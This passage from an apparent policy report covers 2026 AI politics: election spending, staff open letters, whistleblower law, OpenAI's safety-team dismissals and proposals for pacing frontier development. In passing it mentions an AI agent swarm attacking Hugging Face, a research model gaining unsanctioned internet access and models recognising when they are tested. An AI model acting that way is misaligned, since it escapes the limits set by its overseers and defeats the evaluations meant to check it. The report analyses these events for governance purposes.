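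| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, among others | To make the industry's money a burden for candidates who receive it | All five of the candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors, among others | Much the same | All six of the candidates it opposed lost |

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. An early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, WYSU (2026) reported. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had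 also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but didn't replace him with an opponent of regulation.

In competitive general elections, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of that spending differ. Gage reports $3.2 million from official filings, White (2026) gives nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and Stan gives $4.8 million. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the election.

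Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claim 11 wins and no losses between them. Both count the defeat of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the wins cover ten candidates. Almost all ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' spending from that of the national swing to Democrats. The swing may also help explain Leading the Future's defeats and the difference in results between Public First's Democrats and its Republicans.

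It is also hard to say how much voters cared about AI. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because voters who dislike data centres might have voted for the same party anyway. Hashim expects the new Congress to be much more likely to pass strong AI laws. Its members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and had Public First's support.

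The money can have effects that don't show up in election results. A legislator who watched the Bores race might quietly drop a bill even if no super PAC spends anything on their race. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The $27.9 million in Gage's count and the roughly $20 million that Leading the Future had left make up about a third of that. The rest may include state races, issue advertising, running costs and unpaid pledges.

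The money for stricter rules also came partly from the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit linked to Public First's super PACs. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections. That condition has some value, but the non-profit can use Anthropic's money for staff and issue advertising, which can leave more of other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic may sincerely want the laws it supports, and it would have to obey them too. It would also prefer laws that fit the way it already works, so legislators still need to hear from people who want stricter AI rules and have no AI company to protect.

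## Company staff: public letters, contact with outsiders and proposals to slow down

AI company staff are hard to assign to one side of the debate over rules. Their pay, and often the value of their shares, depends on the company doing well, yet in 2026 more than a thousand of them publicly asked for a way to slow the industry down. They know things about frontier models that legislators don't, and companies can't easily replace the best of them.

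Researchers have some influence even without speaking publicly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and his account flatters the company, but it is plausible given how much firms pay to attract top scientists.

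People who label data or moderate content have much less of this power, and researchers may be losing theirs as AI does more of their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If it is roughly right, staff who want to use their influence should do so soon.

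### Three letters

Staff at Google and OpenAI began signing the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" on 26 February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. They wanted the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They also wanted the companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Nearly a thousand employees eventually signed, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

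OpenAI seemed to agree with Anthropic at first. Sam Altman said the company had the same red lines, and Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes how OpenAI hoped to enforce them. It wanted to keep its models in the cloud and off devices such as autonomous weapons, and to have researchers with security clearances track how the military used them. But Altman was already negotiating a separate deal, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a report in The Atlantic. OpenAI announced the deal hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed.

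The signatories did not get the united refusal they wanted, even if OpenAI's contract contains limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that employees of rival companies also filed a court brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

Companies, not employees, signed the next letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Microsoft organised and which was dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. They argued against restricting open-weight models, on the grounds that outsiders can examine and repair them, while a few closed models would be single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common way to improve models. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it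 published a reply in which Amodei denied ever wanting to ban open weights but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development, usually by agreement among several developers. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, because AI might soon automate AI research and no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

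| Letter | Who signed | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February | Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI | A joint refusal of two military uses of AI | OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within days |
| "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", 24 July | 235 companies | No ban or limit on open-weight models | Anthropic published a reply |
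| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | 1,134 employees of frontier developers on the first day; 1,324 by 2 August | US support for international tools to slow AI development if necessary | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; detailed proposals came in the autumn |

The last letter was only partly a staff protest, because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 (almost a quarter) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. They apparently saw some risk in signing, even though two of the largest employers supported the letter.

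Support varied by company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a count that divides signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. By that count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX's xAI was conspicuously missing. The 96% of staff at the first three companies who had not signed may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the letter.

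The signatories also disagreed among themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI creates ever better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down to survive. A colleague who signed as @viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns that AI could destroy humanity, thought the wording was far too soft, given that experts, by his account, disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. According to thezvi, the request was vague so that people with very different fears could sign it.

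OpenAI's support for both July letters is harder to explain. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and AISI found in mid-2026 that the best ones were only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. A company can consistently support both letters if pacing applies only to the best models and lasts a few months. If the leading companies stopped for a year, open models might catch up, and any limit would then have to cover the developers whom the first July letter was meant to protect.

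### What staff may tell outsiders

Technology companies normally require staff to sign confidentiality agreements. These protect model designs and customers' data, but they can also stop an employee from describing a danger. The Hill reported in June 2024 on a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They wrote that broad agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault, and they asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risk. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

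California's SB 53 overrides such agreements in some cases. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken SB 53. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

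These rules don't protect engineers outside the safety team, although a more general California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but somebody employed in San Francisco probably can't rely on them. They extend to contractors and, in some circumstances, to people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

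SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include METR or journalists. An employee who wants to tell an outside evaluator about a weak safeguard therefore depends mostly on the company's permission, such as the permission in Anthropic's agreement with METR. Permission works best when it is written down and specific. A company could list the kinds of information staff may share, name someone to answer questions about doubtful cases within a day, and correct honest mistakes rather than punish them. It could still punish anyone who sold secrets to a competitor.

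### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

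In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, and denied that they had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

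The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking to The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. In separate accounts, each described the firings. Korbak said OpenAI had given the reason only orally, as "the way I communicated with METR", and that talking to METR was part of the job. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, and that the company had granted this access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it on request. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term corporate interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it for work with other companies.

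The public doesn't know what information OpenAI says they mishandled, who received it, whether it did any harm, or whether OpenAI has dismissed other employees for similar conduct. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides may be partly right, because a researcher doing valuable safety work can still break an information rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees it finds inconvenient.

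OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, including the privacy of the people concerned. It could still let an independent lawyer read the evidence and state whether the rules were clear and whether the company applied them evenly. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. METR did publish another test of OpenAI's systems later that month, which is mildly reassuring, though the testing may have come before the dismissals. OpenAI staff who talk to evaluators have learned that doing so may be risky, but they still don't know what contact is allowed.

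### A race between two companies

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" said competition keeps each company from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* refers to the standard model of this problem, the prisoner's dilemma. In the following example with invented numbers, companies A and B each choose to slow down or race, and a higher number is a better result for that company.

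| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, even if neither is reckless and both understand the danger.

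In both cases racing gains a company 1 point. A promise to slow down doesn't change that, but a penalty can. Suppose an inspector has probability *p* of catching a company that races and imposing a penalty of *F* points. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, so racing stops being worthwhile once *p* × *F* is at least 1. Detection has no effect if there is no penalty, but with a penalty of 4 points, a 25% chance of detection is just enough.

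The chance of detection needed to deter a company from breaking the agreement also depends on the prize. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 5, a company would gain 5 points by breaking the agreement, and a penalty of 4 would not stop it even if detection were certain. This is a serious worry with automated AI research, because the first company to automate it might stay ahead for good. The model also leaves out the chance that racing ends in a disaster that hurts the winner too. Anyone who believed in that risk would find slowing down more attractive.

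### The autumn proposals, and OpenAI's pauses

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on frontier developers to agree immediately on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the developers would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The legislators did not mean the framework to replace laws, but they thought AI was advancing faster than governments could act. In the two-company example, their framework would raise the chance of detection, but it doesn't specify a penalty.

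Later that month, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within 6–12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. His November essay adds a legal plan that includes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

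The political scientist David Karpf objects that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the evaluators, matter only because serious government penalties back them up (Karpf's newsletter (2026), *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The banking example supports his objection. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but that penalty is probably small compared with the lead in a market worth trillions.

The White House accord of 29 September doesn't include a penalty either. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That month the White House also announced an incident hotline between the United States and China, which is the closest thing to the international effort that staff had asked for. The hotline may help after an accident, but neither government can use it to check how fast the other's companies are developing AI.

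OpenAI has nevertheless slowed down on its own at least three times. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to pause model training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

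These pauses show that a company can stop alone. They are weaker evidence about whether it would give up a lead, because each was a short response to a fault at OpenAI itself, and OpenAI decided when to start again. It still launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An 11-day pause gives engineers time to repair a test environment, but a company would lose far more customers by pausing for the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

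### What a limit would measure

Any agreement to slow down needs a numerical limit. The total computing power used in training is the obvious candidate, since large data centres are hard to hide. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the figure SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. Better methods now produce much of the improvement that once required more computing power, so a limit on computing power alone would miss much of the progress.

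OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes to track how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The model reads a text it has never seen and assigns a probability to each next token. If the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over all of them:

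loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to reading models' chains of thought.

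They may not have long to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss figures OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on its own private code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Models would cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 in about seven weeks at the new rate, compared with about 11 months at the old one. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, so it could easily change.

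The measure has technical problems. David Manheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does (Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. The first has a loss of 1.0 per token and the second 0.8, so the second looks more advanced when it isn't. Measuring loss per character would fix this. The companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, which an outside body such as AISI could keep secret.

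Cheating on a limit on pre-training perplexity is hard to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They think perplexity limits would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI development.

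Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay at the limit and still make its models much better at AI research.

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would instead rely on tests of dangerous abilities. If one developer's model failed, all developers would pause. The paper cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should stop when they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such tests come closest to measuring what people fear, but models can now often tell when they are being tested. Several measures together would be harder to fool than one, and Anthropic's figures for AI-led research, the oversight of agents and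 the use of computing power would be sensible additions.

### Catching a company that cheats

Even good measures need someone to check them. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain how to interpret what they saw. An evaluator with that much access would probably notice a large secret training run, but might struggle to prove that ordinary research had gone faster than an agreement allowed.

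Employees may be the best placed to detect a breach, because a company can't train a frontier model without many of them knowing. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 20 people know about a breach and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, which is above the 25% needed to deter cheating in the two-company example. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance to 1%, the chance of a report falls to about 18%, which is below that threshold.

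The decisions are not actually independent, because colleagues talk and a single dismissal can frighten all of them. The calculation still shows why any pacing agreement should include whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects reports about catastrophic danger or breaches of that law, so reports that a company broke a private agreement with other companies might not qualify. A pacing law could protect reports of such breaches and add the official evaluators to the list of people whom staff may tell.

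### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Competition law allows a company to slow down by itself, but it restricts agreements between competitors to slow down together much more tightly. American courts generally treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits, and a safety motive may not help. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

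A pacing agreement might be more likely to survive an antitrust challenge if it looked like a safety standard, such as a rule that nobody trains past a certain point without a working monitor. But companies have little reason to risk triple damages by being the first to test this in court. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI also mentioned antitrust when signing the July letter.

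Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The request warrants caution, because executives who meet to discuss training schedules could easily move on to prices or researchers' pay. It would be safer for companies to ask for a law that limits all of them. American courts protect joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition. A state can also shield an agreement from federal competition law by clearly authorising and actively supervising it. The five legislators' statement does neither, but some of them could introduce a bill that does both.

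If Congress preferred an exemption, it could write one that covers only safety limits and expires after two years. It could also require companies to have an official at every meeting and publish every agreement. Companies that mainly wanted time for safety work would lose little under those terms.

### Developers in China

An agreement among American companies would not bind their Chinese competitors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports a common fear that slowing down would give China an advantage. Some experts answer that the two countries could make a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with limits and inspections on both sides.

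The comparison has limits because inspectors can count missiles but would struggle to find an improvement in a training method, which may be a few hundred lines of code. They could check data centres more easily, and could learn something about the largest models from the number of chips and the electricity they use. But neither government is likely to welcome foreign inspectors into buildings where its military may also run AI.

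American companies could slow down a little even if Chinese companies did not. A pause of two or three months would use up only part of the lead that AISI measured. Chinese developers also seem to learn from American models by distillation, so fewer American releases might slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while talking to China. The controls would help preserve the American lead, but Chinese officials will find it harder to accept a limit on how fast they develop AI from a country that is also trying to restrict their access to chips.

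### Who gains from a slower race

Critics pointed out that the companies asking to slow AI development were the ones leading it. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's plan "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, called for restraint. Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" will not reassure anyone who suspects a cartel.

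A fixed limit would hurt the leading companies first, because once the best one reached it, the others could keep improving until they caught up. Pacing is criticized both for helping rivals catch up and for shutting them out, but it can't do both to the same rival. A limit set as a yearly rate of improvement would protect incumbents by keeping companies in their current order. So would expensive duties for companies nowhere near the frontier. The details therefore matter more than the general idea, and the leading companies should not be the only ones drafting them.

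Anthropic's employees and executives would make a real sacrifice if the company stopped before its competitors did, and so far they have asked for a rule that would apply to everyone at once. That request doesn't show whether they are sincere, because in the two-company example it would come both from people who honestly feared a catastrophe and from people who wanted credit for caution without sacrificing anything. Anthropic could make its position more convincing by publishing the conditions under which it would stop alone and letting METR judge whether it had met them.
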